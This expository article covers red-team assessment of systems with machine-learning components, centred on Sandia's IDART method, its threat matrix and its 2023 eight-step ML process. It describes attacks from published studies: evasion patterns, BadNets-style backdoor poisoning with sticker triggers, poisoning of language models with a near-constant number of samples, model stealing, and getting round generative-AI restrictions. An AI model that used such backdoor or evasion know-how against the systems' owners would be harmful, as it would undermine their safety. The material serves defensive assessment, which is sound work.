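# Red-team assessments of systems with a machine-learning component: steps, staffing and rules of engagement

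## What red teaming is and what a machine-learning component adds

Red teaming means examining a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can defend it better. Red teams developed their methods on networks, control systems and weapons whose behaviour engineers had designed step by step. Many systems now contain a machine-learning (ML) component, such as a camera that reads road signs or software that picks people out of video. An ML component learns its behaviour from examples, so a team that wants to know how it might fail has to ask about those examples as well as the code.

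Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons, defines red teaming as authorised, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes. The definition appears in *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course for officials who commission such work. Authorisation distinguishes a red team from real attackers. "Adversary-based" means that the team considers what particular opponents want, know and can do, instead of working down a general list of flaws. The assessment is a judgement about the system, and because its purpose is defence, the findings go to the people who can fix the problems. The underlying question, in the course's words, is "Secure from whom?" Sandia's current team still uses the definition on its web page, *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments*, but now puts more weight on working with the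 system owner.

Penetration testing is narrower than red teaming. It checks whether a team can get past the controls that guard a system and its data, and by what methods. Robbins and colleagues list it as one of eight types of red teaming, and Sandia National Laboratories (2017) kept it in a later version of the list. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) instead treats the two as separate exercises. In its account, a penetration test starts from vulnerabilities and demonstrates what an intruder could do with them, while a red team exercise covers an organisation's policies, processes and defences as a whole. This wider sense of red teaming suits ML better, because an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign may need access only to the sign, not to the car's computer, and a test of access controls would miss that.

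*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023), the slides of a talk by a Sandia researcher, compares red-team assessment with test and evaluation, a related practice. Testers check a system and its parts against stated requirements and validate measurable quantities. Assessors look for vulnerabilities and their impacts "even if specifications and requirements are met". For an ML component, testers measure its score on a validation set (examples that the developers held back from training) and check that certain defences are in place. Assessors examine how the component performs on real-world data and what possible attacks would do to it.

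Other sources describe the relationship between red teaming and testing differently. *AI Red Teaming*, a page from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, treats AI red teaming as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, describes a hand-over in which a red team uncovers threats and testers then test against them. Both views are compatible with Smith's contrast, which concerns the question each group asks and leaves open where the group belongs in an organisation. The contrast is also useful when choosing an assessment, since Robbins and colleagues advise that red teaming may be the wrong choice where compliance testing is enough.

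The rules of engagement are the first of two documents that set the terms of the work before it begins. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints on the execution of a security test. Once the system's owner and the red team have agreed on them, the team may carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time. The rules set out what the team may touch, when, and with what safeguards. For a machine-learning component, they might also cover whether the team may alter training data or only send inputs to the finished model.

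The other is the threat model, which describes the adversary the team assumes, including its goal, knowledge, access and resources. NIST's *threat modeling* entry is broader and covers any risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side of a system or a piece of data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on learned models, classifies each attack partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A verdict such as "robust" means little without a threat model, because a sign reader that withstands a passer-by with a sticker may still be vulnerable to a contractor who trains the model.

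### The component and the system around it

Academic studies usually examine a model on its own. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), the Sandia paper that adapts an eight-step red-team process to ML, examines the model as part of a larger system. The machine-learning component consists of a data-processing module and a trained model, and it sits within a data pipeline. A sensor captures data, software prepares it, the model produces a result, and the system stores the result, shows it to a person or acts on it.

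Someone could interfere at any hand-over along that path. An attacker who can change a configuration file, such as one that sets the threshold at which the system takes an action, may not need to study the model. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that the impact of an attack can depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model.

The life cycle in the Sandia paper starts with developers collecting and labelling data, such as pictures of signs tagged with the signs' names, well before any of this equipment is switched on. The data have to represent the task, and Smith and colleagues call it a key limitation of ML when training data don't match the conditions of use. Public datasets help to fill gaps, but they also let outsiders insert bad examples. Data that an organisation gathers alone may be safer in that respect but may cover too little.

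The next step is feature engineering, in which developers turn raw data into a form the model can use. They filter out noise, scale values to a standard range or extract the properties they think matter. How much of this they do depends on the model. A deep neural network can take in raw images, whereas an older method such as a support vector machine may need someone to extract features first. In both cases, the developers decide which information to keep and which to discard.

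In the third phase, experimentation, a developer tunes the learning algorithm to improve a chosen measure of performance. For a neural network, this can mean trying different architectures, learning rates and lengths of training. This phase produces a trained model, and deployment puts the model and the data processing into the working system. Some systems stop learning at that point, while others keep updating the model as new data arrive, sometimes with a person labelling the new examples. These updates help against concept drift (change over time in the data that a deployed model receives).

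An assessment team typically receives only the last product of this chain and some documentation, which reveal very little about the earlier steps. People can read the rules in ordinary source code, but a trained model is a large set of numbers, and the owner often does not expose even those. If the developers of a sign reader had no pictures of signs under snow, for example, the team would find the gap only by seeing the training data or by thinking to test signs under snow. A detail that the noise filter removed, or a performance measure that rewarded the wrong thing, would be similarly hard to find. Smith and colleagues therefore say that an assessment would ideally begin before deployment, with access to the intermediate steps and the reasons for the design decisions.

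### Evasion, poisoning, stealing and misuse

The Sandia paper sorts deliberate attacks on ML into four classes. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, not the model, so that the model gets it wrong. One of the paper's examples comes from *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), in which Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern on a shirt that made YOLOv2, a widely used detector, overlook the wearer. The attack succeeded 74 percent of the time in digital tests and 57 percent with a real shirt. An earlier pattern that had worked on stiff cardboard succeeded only 18 percent of the time when the researchers printed it on a shirt, which wrinkles as the wearer moves.

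Poisoning, which the Sandia paper also calls subversion, happens earlier. The attacker tampers with training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a hidden response to a chosen signal. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted such a response in a classifier of US road signs. The classifier read ordinary stop signs about as well as an untampered model did, but it classified stop signs with a particular small sticker as speed-limit signs more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They made sure that no cars were near and removed the note afterwards. Rules of engagement are meant to settle such precautions beforehand.

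*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), a well-known evasion study, also used stickers on stop signs and is easy to confuse with the BadNets attack. Its black and white stickers exploited errors that an honestly trained classifier already made, and they caused the intended misreading in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle. A defender against the BadNets attack has to ask who supplied the model and its data, but that question would not have helped here because nobody had tampered with the model.

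Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. More recent work suggests that poisoning can require less control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger datasets for the larger models. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, but in these experiments the number of malicious documents needed stayed nearly the same as the datasets grew. Larger datasets therefore gave little protection by dilution.

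Stealing means learning a model's workings, or the data behind it, through repeated queries. The attacker may gain expensive intellectual property or private information, such as whose records a medical model was trained on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges a large recent case of the first kind, in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and trained their own models on the answers. Training one model on another's output is also a common and legitimate technique, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it in a long-running debate over where standard practice becomes fraud. An assessment team can measure how much a model reveals through queries, but whether a given customer is stealing depends partly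 on the terms of service.

Misuse differs from the other categories because the model works as it should, but someone uses it for a harmful purpose it was not built for. Smith and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, altered audio or video that spreads disinformation, and Smith's slides include a fake video of Barack Obama made with the comedian Jordan Peele. Making the model more accurate would not help in such a case. NIST's terms are slightly different. Vassilev and colleagues classify the theft of models and data as a privacy compromise, and list misuse only for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

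Such demonstrations do not always carry over to products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks meant to hide road signs on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, although the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent against other sign-recognition models. Yet some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, a far higher success rate than originally reported.

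Part of the explanation lies outside the sign-recognition model. Once the cars detected a sign, they remembered it until they had passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once. If each of *n* moments is independent and the attack works with probability *p*, the chance of hiding a sign is *pⁿ* and the chance of faking one is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each moment succeeds about 35 percent of the time overall, while a faking attack that works only 20 percent of the time at each moment succeeds about 89 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues use a fuller model and rank the two attacks the same way. A team that tested only the sign-recognition model would have overestimated the danger of hidden signs and underestimated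 the danger of fake ones.

### Meeting the specification and failing anyway

The BadNets experiment shows that a model can score well on a test even after someone has tampered with it. Gu and colleagues imagine a buyer who keeps back some labelled pictures for testing, sets a minimum accuracy and accepts any model that reaches it. An untampered model averaged 90.0 percent accuracy on clean pictures. The three tampered models, each with a different sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent. A buyer who required 87 percent would have accepted all three tampered models, because the test pictures contained no stickers.

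A buyer who set a minimum score for each type of sign might have rejected one of the tampered models, which scored 76.3 percent on speed-limit signs against the untampered model's 88.3 percent. The other two tampered models came closer to the untampered one, and one of them beat it on average. Better specifications make tampering easier to catch but can't rule it out, because a validation score measures performance only on inputs like those in the validation set, and an attacker can choose others.

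A machine-learning component can fail on new data even without an attacker. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) lists reasons why results from particular tests are hard to generalise, including models' sensitivity to small changes in input, their opacity, and the complicated way their output depends on training data. Developers also change these systems' configuration quickly, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use.

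Smith and colleagues therefore give their assessment team three jobs: looking for cyber weaknesses around the component, trying adversarial attacks on it, and checking how well it performs. The performance check involves no adversary, so it falls outside Sandia's own definition of red teaming, which may be why they call the method "red-teaming inspired". Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue. The wider scope makes sense for a system owner, because a car that runs a stop sign does the same damage whether the system misread the sign because of a sticker or snow. Performance can also decline over time without an attack. In the Sandia paper's example, a system that recognises vehicles has to be updated as manufacturers bring out new models. Otherwise, its score on the original test pictures can stay the same while it gets worse at recognising the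 vehicles on the road.

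## Sandia's red-team method before machine learning

Sandia National Laboratories had assessed computer systems from an adversary's point of view for more than 25 years before it adapted its process to machine learning in 2023. Michael Skroch started its Information Design Assurance Red Team (IDART) in 1996, according to *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses*, a Sandia press release from around mid-2000. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was one of the team's main sponsors, and Skroch later became a program manager there. The trade magazine eWeek traced the team's processes to design and assessment techniques that Sandia had developed over 50 years.

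IDART names both a team and a method. Sandia still uses the method, mainly for systems in design, alongside separate methods for working networks and for field devices such as remote sensors. Waymire (2024), a Sandia manager, presented IDART as a current method in the seminar talk *IDART (Information Design Assurance Red Team)*.

In AFCEA's magazine profile *Information Systems See Red*, program manager Ruth Duggan said the team had about 20 core members and could call on more than 120 other Sandia experts. For an energy plant, the team would bring in people who design energy production and distribution systems. Duggan reasoned that an adversary can't learn everything either and would hire the expertise it lacked. An assessment generally took eight to 12 weeks.

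### Working back from a nightmare

In Sandia National Laboratories' *Information Design Assurance Red Team*, a web page about the method, the laboratory lists five high-level activities:

1. Characterise the target system and its architecture.
2. Identify nightmare consequences.
3. Analyse the system's security strengths and weaknesses.
4. Identify vulnerabilities that could lead to the nightmare consequences.
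5. Document the results and recommend fixes in order of priority.

Nightmare consequences are the outcomes that the system owner most wants to prevent. In *Red Team versus the Agents*, Gibbs (2000) quotes Duggan's usual question to owners, "What's your worst nightmare?" The team then tried to make it happen. The question comes early, and *An Adversary's View of Your Digital System* (McCrory, Parks and Hutchinson, 2015), a Sandia paper on nuclear power plants, lists the answer among the products of planning, along with the rules of engagement and a specific threat model.

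Starting from consequences can lead a team to parts of a system that look unimportant. In Sandia National Laboratories' example of a coal-fired power plant, the equipment that cleans the smoke isn't needed to generate electricity, but an attacker who disabled it might force the plant to shut down for environmental reasons. Sandia notes in its training slides, *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), that its teams sometimes find more serious consequences than the customer had named.

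The team characterises the system by collecting documents, interviewing staff and checking whether the built system matches its design. It then describes the system in several ways, which McCrory and colleagues call views. One view might show where the equipment is, while others might show what each part does or how the system changes over its life. The team uses the views to find single points of failure and the parts an attacker would value most, and it checks them with the customer.

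The team next connects weaknesses to consequences. One technique in the 2008 slides is an attack tree, with a consequence at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. Blocking one necessary condition closes every path that depends on it, but the owner is safe from that consequence only if every path is closed. A finding that every path is closed covers only the paths the team thought of, and Sandia acknowledges in the same slides that some vulnerabilities always remain unknown.

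In the method McCrory and colleagues describe, the team brainstorms attacks and saves them all in a complete attack graph, a diagram of the steps from an attacker's first access to the final goal. The team then screens out attacks that the assumed adversary could not carry out. After that, it applies the rules of engagement and marks which of the remaining attacks are in bounds. This order is useful because attacks the team is not allowed to try stay on record as possible dangers.

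McCrory and colleagues call trying out attacks "engagement". It is not one of the five activities, but a team can do it at any point between planning and reporting to supply missing data, test a hypothesis or demonstrate an attack. When a system exists only as a design, there may be little to attack, so much of an assessment can be analysis on paper. They still recommend assessing a system at this stage, because changes to a design cost less than changes to a finished system.

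The method also depends on the two sides sharing information freely. The owner's staff share documents and join discussions, and the assessors are open about what they are doing. Duggan told AFCEA that a typical team had three to five IDART members and one to three customer representatives. She wanted customers involved because they would have to act on the results.

Robbins and colleagues find that cooperative assessments usually cost less, often uncover more vulnerabilities and are more likely to lead to immediate improvements. They accept that a red team with little information may imitate an adversary's limitations more realistically, and that an unannounced assessment doesn't influence how the defenders behave. But a team without cooperation has to gather its own information and usually needs a go-between, known as a white team.

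The case for cooperation is strongest when the assumed adversary is powerful. Duggan's team most often imitated a terrorist organisation with the resources of a small nation-state, which could corrupt insiders and buy design information. Giving the team the documents saves it weeks of gathering information that such an adversary could obtain anyway. When the team imitates a weaker adversary, it has to avoid using knowledge that the adversary wouldn't have. That may be why Robbins and colleagues say that free access to data requires a stricter process.

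### Imitating an adversary

Before looking for attacks, IDART assessors write profiles of the system's most likely attackers, which they call adversary models. Each model covers the attacker's knowledge, access and resources, which the team can measure. It also covers motivation and risk tolerance, which are harder to measure but affect what the attacker will try. In the 2000 press release, team members described their model cyberterrorist as someone who avoids capture, looks for places that people have forgotten to defend, and would ignore a firewall if there was an open modem. A typical hacker might not mind getting caught afterwards and might even want the notoriety.

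The models help the team decide which attacks deserve attention. Duggan told AFCEA that if a break-in would cost $100,000, an individual hacker probably isn't behind it. The models also guard against what McCrory and colleagues call mirroring, in which defenders assume that attackers share their values and would never do something with very grave consequences.

No red team can imitate every adversary. *Red Team Methodology*, a page from Sandia's former website, illustrates this with two red teams and three adversaries. Team A can imitate adversaries A and B, while team B can imitate only adversary B. A system owner worried about adversary B can hire either team, but one worried about adversary C needs a different team or perhaps a combination of teams. If team A found no weaknesses, the owner would therefore still know little about whether the system could withstand adversary C.

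Even a team with the right skills may not use all of them in a given assessment. Sandia argues that without an adversary model and records of what the team did, the owner would never know that the team's imitation of the adversary was incomplete. Red teams also learn from each job, which is usually desirable, but a team that has learned a new trick may no longer behave like the adversary it is supposed to represent. Similarly, a team of network specialists may be unable to imitate an adversary who knows how to poison a machine-learning system's training data.

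### The Generic Threat Matrix

Sandia also developed a standard scale for adversaries. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) presents this scale, the Generic Threat Matrix. It has eight levels, and level 1 is the most dangerous. Duggan and colleagues wanted intelligence agencies to be able to warn electricity companies about a group's capabilities without revealing classified details such as its name.

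The matrix has seven measures in two families. Three describe commitment:

- **Intensity** is how far the group will go and what it will risk. At the high level, members accept imprisonment or death, including the deaths of bystanders.
- **Stealth** is its ability to keep its goal, structure and activities secret.
- **Time** is how long it can spend on planning, developing and deploying an attack.

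The other four describe resources:

- **Technical personnel** are the members who can build and deploy weapons, including software. The numbers are relative and don't give an exact headcount.
- **Cyber knowledge** is skill with computers, networks and automated systems.
- **Kinetic knowledge** is skill with physical systems and forces.
- **Access** is the ability to place a member inside a restricted system, for example by blackmailing an employee or breaking into a poorly protected network.

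| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
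| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

At least three measures change from each level to the next, so that a real group should resemble one level more closely than its neighbours. Duggan and colleagues do not use money as a measure because its value changes and is hard to translate into capability. They treat it as a multiplier that can buy knowledge or access but may reduce stealth, since a group that deals with outsiders is easier to detect. They also leave out motivation, which IDART's adversary models include.

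The researchers relied on professional judgement and tested the matrix partly on past cases. They matched the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia to levels 1 to 3, and an American and his group of followers who vandalised power substations to level 6. These cases show that the matrix can sort known attacks, but the researchers had to infer many capabilities from news reports and assume that a single organisation was responsible for the attacks on Estonia.

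The matrix isn't entirely consistent. Duggan and colleagues call its measures independent, but also say that a group with more technical personnel will necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access. Their own table contradicts the second claim, since level 7 has more personnel than level 6 but less knowledge.

McCrory and colleagues report that IDART rarely uses the matrix unchanged. For nuclear plants, they added columns for nuclear engineering knowledge and motivation. They placed a disgruntled employee slightly below level 6 but with medium access, instead of the low access that is standard for level 6. The level number alone would not have shown the greater access that makes an insider dangerous.

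### Four questions for the person who commissions the work

Sandia's team concluded from experience that many failed assessments had problems outside the technical work. The 2007 course *Red Teaming for Program Managers* therefore takes officials through four decisions: whether they need a red team, what it should do, who should be on it and how they will use what it delivers.

Robbins and colleagues recommend red teaming for complex systems in hostile environments, especially where developers have worried more about function than security. They advise considering something else in several situations, besides the case where compliance testing is enough:

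- Nobody knows the environment in which the system will operate, or there are too many possible ones.
- The owner has already identified the security problems.
- The risk or consequence of an attack is negligible.
- A static model, a test bench or a tool could do the job.
- The owner is not prepared for an extreme answer.

The second decision is which of eight types of red teaming to use, and managers often have to combine several. Design assurance, the type closest to IDART's name and usual work, examines a system during development and doesn't need a working version. Analytical red teaming uses formal and mathematical methods to explore an adversary's options. In gaming, people play out scenarios. Behavioural red teaming records how a particular adversary might act, so that defenders can recognise the signs. Hypothesis testing uses experiments to compare security ideas, while benchmarking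 measures a system against a specification or an earlier version. Penetration testing usually needs a working system. Operational red teaming sets an active adversary against a system in realistic conditions, live or simulated.

The advice on rules of engagement varies with the type. For hypothesis testing, Robbins and colleagues warn managers to make sure the rules are "not too limiting", and Sandia repeated the warning in its *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017). One of the course's sample hypotheses is that several partial layers of defence work better than a single strong one. If the rules banned the attacks most likely to get through the layers, the experiment would favour the hypothesis whether or not it was true. For operational work, where the team might damage something, the course puts more emphasis on authorisation, reducing risks and checking that the team stays within its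 limits.

On the third decision, Robbins and colleagues argue that developers should not red-team their own system. Their reasons include "You Find What You Look For", meaning that developers tend to check for the problems they already had in mind, and "You Can't Say Your Baby is Ugly", since people find it hard to criticise their own work. Even if a conflict of interest doesn't bias the findings, it may affect how much other people trust them.

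A red team can be independent in this sense and still cooperate with developers, who can explain the system and leave the judgement to others. The team also doesn't have to come from a separate organisation. Managers should ask a prospective team whether it has a conflict of interest and how it knows, whether it has the necessary specialists, and how another team could reproduce its results.

The last decision is what to do after the assessment. An owner can use an attack graph to find places for defences, or rerun an attack tool to check a repair and test later versions of the system. Robbins and colleagues advise managers to set aside time for this work and to consider whether staff will need training.

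### What the early exercises found

The 2000 press release reported that over two years the team had broken into, or devised successful mock attacks on, all 35 information systems it targeted, including some at two very large corporations and several government agencies. The team used only publicly available attacks, and sometimes told clients beforehand exactly how and when it would strike. Ruth Duggan said that strong defences delayed the team by minutes, not hours.

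The number shows that a skilled, well-informed team could find some way into a wide range of systems. It is less useful for estimating how often real attackers would succeed, because it combines actual break-ins with mock attacks and comes from customers who asked for an assessment. Sandia also didn't publish how many of the attacks would have caused a nightmare consequence.

DARPA also used red teams for research. In *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999), Brad Wood and Ruth Duggan describe applying Sandia's process to five projects of DARPA's Information Technology Office, and consider it especially beneficial while designers can still make improvements. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports that two DARPA programmes had run more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams since April 1999. Kewley and Bouchard explain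 in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (2001) that some of these experiments tested carefully formulated hypotheses about defence. One lesson from early experiments, included in Sandia's 2008 slides, was that the placement of network protections greatly affects how well they work.

The most detailed public account concerns a defence built at Sandia itself. Sandia Lab News (2000) reported that in March 2000, cooperating programs called agents protected five networked computers from a four-person red team for two full working days. The agents' developers invited the red team back in September for a longer test, which Gibbs watched. This time, the agents protected a system that sent lists of approved visitors to guards at sensitive facilities. The red team had a poster-sized attack tree and six targets, or flags.

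On the second day, the team asked one of the agents' programmers to play a corrupt insider and plant a fault in the software. The guard's computer then displayed the name of an unapproved person, and the agents didn't detect this. Over the next three days, the team captured every flag except the last. On the fifth day, a member who had been reading the source code found that the agents would carry out commands from outside. The teams later developed a program that could steal the cryptographic keys officials used to approve names.

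Steven Goldsmith, the lead scientist on the agents, called this last attack the most devastating. If the red team had used it first, they could have taken control of almost any part of the system without an insider's help. The repair took one line of code. The agents' success in March had shown only that four people failed to beat them in two days. The later attacks depended on more time, access to the source code and help from a developer.

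## Sandia's 2023 extension: scope, rules of engagement, threat model and team

In September 2023, six researchers at Sandia published an adaptation of red teaming for systems with a machine-learning component. It appeared in *The ITEA Journal of Test and Evaluation*, which the International Test and Evaluation Association publishes for people who test equipment professionally. Smith and colleagues call it an initial process and a starting point. It has eight steps:

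1. Define the assessment goal and scope: agree on how the ML component affects the system's purpose and on what the team may do.
2. Staff the assessment team: find people who know ML, attacks on ML and the system's field of use.
3. Gather information: collect documents, interview developers and search public sources.
4. Discover and scan: find the places in the system where someone could affect the ML component.
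5. Assess vulnerabilities and ML performance: identify weaknesses and plan how to exploit or test them.
6. Exploit the vulnerabilities and test deployed performance: carry out the plans and record the effects.
7. Analyse the impact: work out how the findings affect what the system is for, and consider remedies.
8. Write the final analysis and report: document the work and recommend improvements.

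The team can return to any step if the impact analysis reveals a gap.

This list is the researchers' own description of red-team practice, and other teams divide the work differently. In the preprint, Smith and colleagues wrote that a typical red-teaming methodology "comprises the following eight steps". In the journal version, they wrote only that it comprises "steps similar to" theirs, and cited a 2017 Sandia document on IDART, the laboratory's older method. Sandia lists five activities for IDART, partly because it counts the study of the target system as one activity and doesn't count staffing. The larger difference is that in steps 5 and 6 the team also tests how well the model performs when nobody is attacking it.

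Both versions assume that a full cyber assessment of the whole system accompanies the ML work. There, the team tries actions such as establishing persistence (keeping a foothold after the first break-in) and elevating privileges (gaining more rights than its first account had). The ML assessment also has a cyber part, but it covers only the infrastructure that supports the model, such as data stores and configuration files. An owner who commissioned only the ML assessment might learn that changing one threshold disables a car's sign reader, but not how hard it would be for an intruder to reach that threshold.

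### What the assessment is for

In the first step, Smith and colleagues ask the team to spell out how the ML component affects the system's purpose, because the same mistake can matter more in one system than in another. For example, a misread speed limit sign may confuse the driver if the model only displays the limit on the dashboard, but it could cause a crash if the model controls the brakes.

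The owner should then give the team access to the system and all the available information about it and its ML component. IDART teams also relied on owners to share information, but the case for sharing is stronger with ML because a team can't reconstruct most of the development decisions from the finished system. In his slides, Smith says the team usually starts with just a high-level overview, and he advises it to note the risks that arise if the owner withholds certain parts. Without the training data, for example, the team can't check for poisoned examples. Noting these risks in the first step helps because the owner can still decide to share more.

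The slides also contain a worksheet for the first conversation with the stakeholder, the person or organisation with an interest in how the system performs. Experts in ML and in adversarial ML outline possible scenarios with the stakeholder. They discuss what an attacker would want, what the practical consequences would be and which possibilities worry the stakeholder most. The worksheet has three columns, for the concern or risk, its consequences and the stakeholder's rating.

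Smith published the worksheet blank and without a rating scale. For a car's sign reader, one row might list a missed stop sign as the concern and a collision at a junction as the consequence, with the highest rating. Another might list the concern that a competitor copies the model, with a lower rating. The conversation is like the IDART team asking an owner about their worst nightmare, but it produces a rated list.

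Filling in the worksheet well takes both the stakeholder and the ML expert, because the stakeholder may not know that a model can leak its training data, and the ML expert may not know that such a leak would break a contract with a hospital. The ratings are provisional, since the stakeholder gives them before any testing and can only rate scenarios that somebody has thought of. During the impact analysis, the team therefore compares its findings with the original worksheet and adds risks that nobody foresaw.

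The worksheet also complicates the order of the steps, because Smith has ML and adversarial-ML experts help define the scope in step 1, but the team doesn't get its staff until step 2. At least some of the experts therefore have to be involved before the owner and the team settle what the assessment will cover.

### From scope to rules of engagement

In the Sandia process, the scope determines both the rules of engagement and the threat model. If the scope includes the training of a sign reader, the threat model can include a contractor who tampers with the training pictures. The rules must then specify whether the team may also tamper with the pictures, and which copy it may use. If the scope includes only the finished car, the threat model may include only people who can put something in front of the camera, and the rules will mostly cover where and when the team may do that.

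This arrangement is convenient, but an owner could narrow the threat model by accident. If the owner keeps the training data out of scope for privacy reasons, the assessment won't cover poisoning, although those reasons wouldn't stop a real attacker. The IDART variant that McCrory and colleagues describe avoids this by keeping attacks that the rules forbid on record. Smith's advice to note the risks of withheld parts could serve a similar purpose, provided the team follows it.

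Smith and colleagues require rules of engagement but say very little about what to put in them. Neither version of the paper gives a template, a checklist or a sample clause. One possible reason is that, in the preprint, they say planning, actions and reporting should follow "the established guidance". Such guidance exists for ordinary security tests. NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115, includes a template for rules of engagement, according to a bulletin from NIST (2008).

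A general template may not cover everything that can go wrong with a system that learns. For example, if a team tests evasion by sending misleading inputs to an ML component that still updates itself after deployment, the model might learn from those inputs, which would turn the test into a poisoning attack on a system in use. To undo the damage, the team or the owner would have to stop the test and restore an earlier version of the model.

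One safeguard is to work on a copy of the system. For the performance tests, Smith and colleagues suggest using containers, which package a program with the software it needs to run, so that the team can change source code without endangering the working system. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-funded red-team exercises at leading AI companies, likewise recommends directing attacks at isolated computing clusters, replicas of the training pipeline and representative checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

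Testing a copy is safer, but the results apply to the real system only if the copy includes the parts that affect them. A copy of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested would need the software that remembered signs as well as the sign-recognition model.

### Describing the attacker

Smith and colleagues ask for one or more threat models but don't explain how to write one. They say the threat model, together with the type of algorithm, the available data and the goal of the assessment, determines which attacks are possible. The team gives priority to attacks that fit the assumed attacker's access.

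The current edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, published in 2025, has a more detailed vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capabilities and knowledge, and record whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.

They distinguish three goals for attacks on predictive AI, which includes models that classify things or estimate quantities:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker prevents other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example with inputs that take the model unusually long to process.
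- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the output that the attacker wants, such as a speed limit where there is a stop sign.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the model or its training data.

Within Sandia's four classes of attack, the same class can serve more than one of these goals. Poisoning, for example, can make a model useless to everyone, which is an availability breakdown, or it can make the model respond to one particular sticker in a way the attacker chose, which is an integrity violation. A stakeholder worried about poisoning therefore still has to say which outcome would be worse.

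For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system. This is narrower than misuse in the Sandia paper. Smith and colleagues would count making a deepfake with an unrestricted tool as misuse, but it would not be misuse enablement under NIST's definition because the tool has no restrictions to get around.

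The catalogue lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI:

| Capability | What it means | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or change some training examples | Poisoning |
| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training | Poisoning the model directly |
| Testing data control | The attacker can alter what the deployed model receives | Evasion |
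| Label limit | The attacker can't choose the labels on training examples | Poisoning with correctly labelled examples |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the learning algorithm's code, including outside libraries | Planting a hidden response when another company trains the model |
| Query access | The attacker can send inputs and see the answers | Stealing |

The label limit is an odd entry because it restricts the attacker. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues use a shorter list that includes resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

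Some attacks need more than one capability. The BadNets attack on road signs requires control of the training data, to plant a response to a sticker, and control of the test data, because somebody has to put the sticker on a real sign to trigger that response. A passer-by couldn't alter the training data, and a contractor who could do so from an office would still need to visit the sign or have an accomplice. If a threat model listed only "poisoning", it would omit the second requirement, and defenders would miss a chance to stop the attack at the roadside.

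The last part of the description is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the ML system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks are in between. For example, the attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

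Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces available to ordinary users. They justify white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. If a thorough white-box attack fails, a less informed attacker using similar methods will probably fail too, but a successful white-box attack doesn't show whether an outsider could do the same.

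Labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" can mislead unless the team defines them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues cite two research groups that differ on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data, and a third that uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has almost everything except that data. Two reports that a model "resisted white-box attacks" could describe different tests, so it is safer to list exactly what the attacker has.

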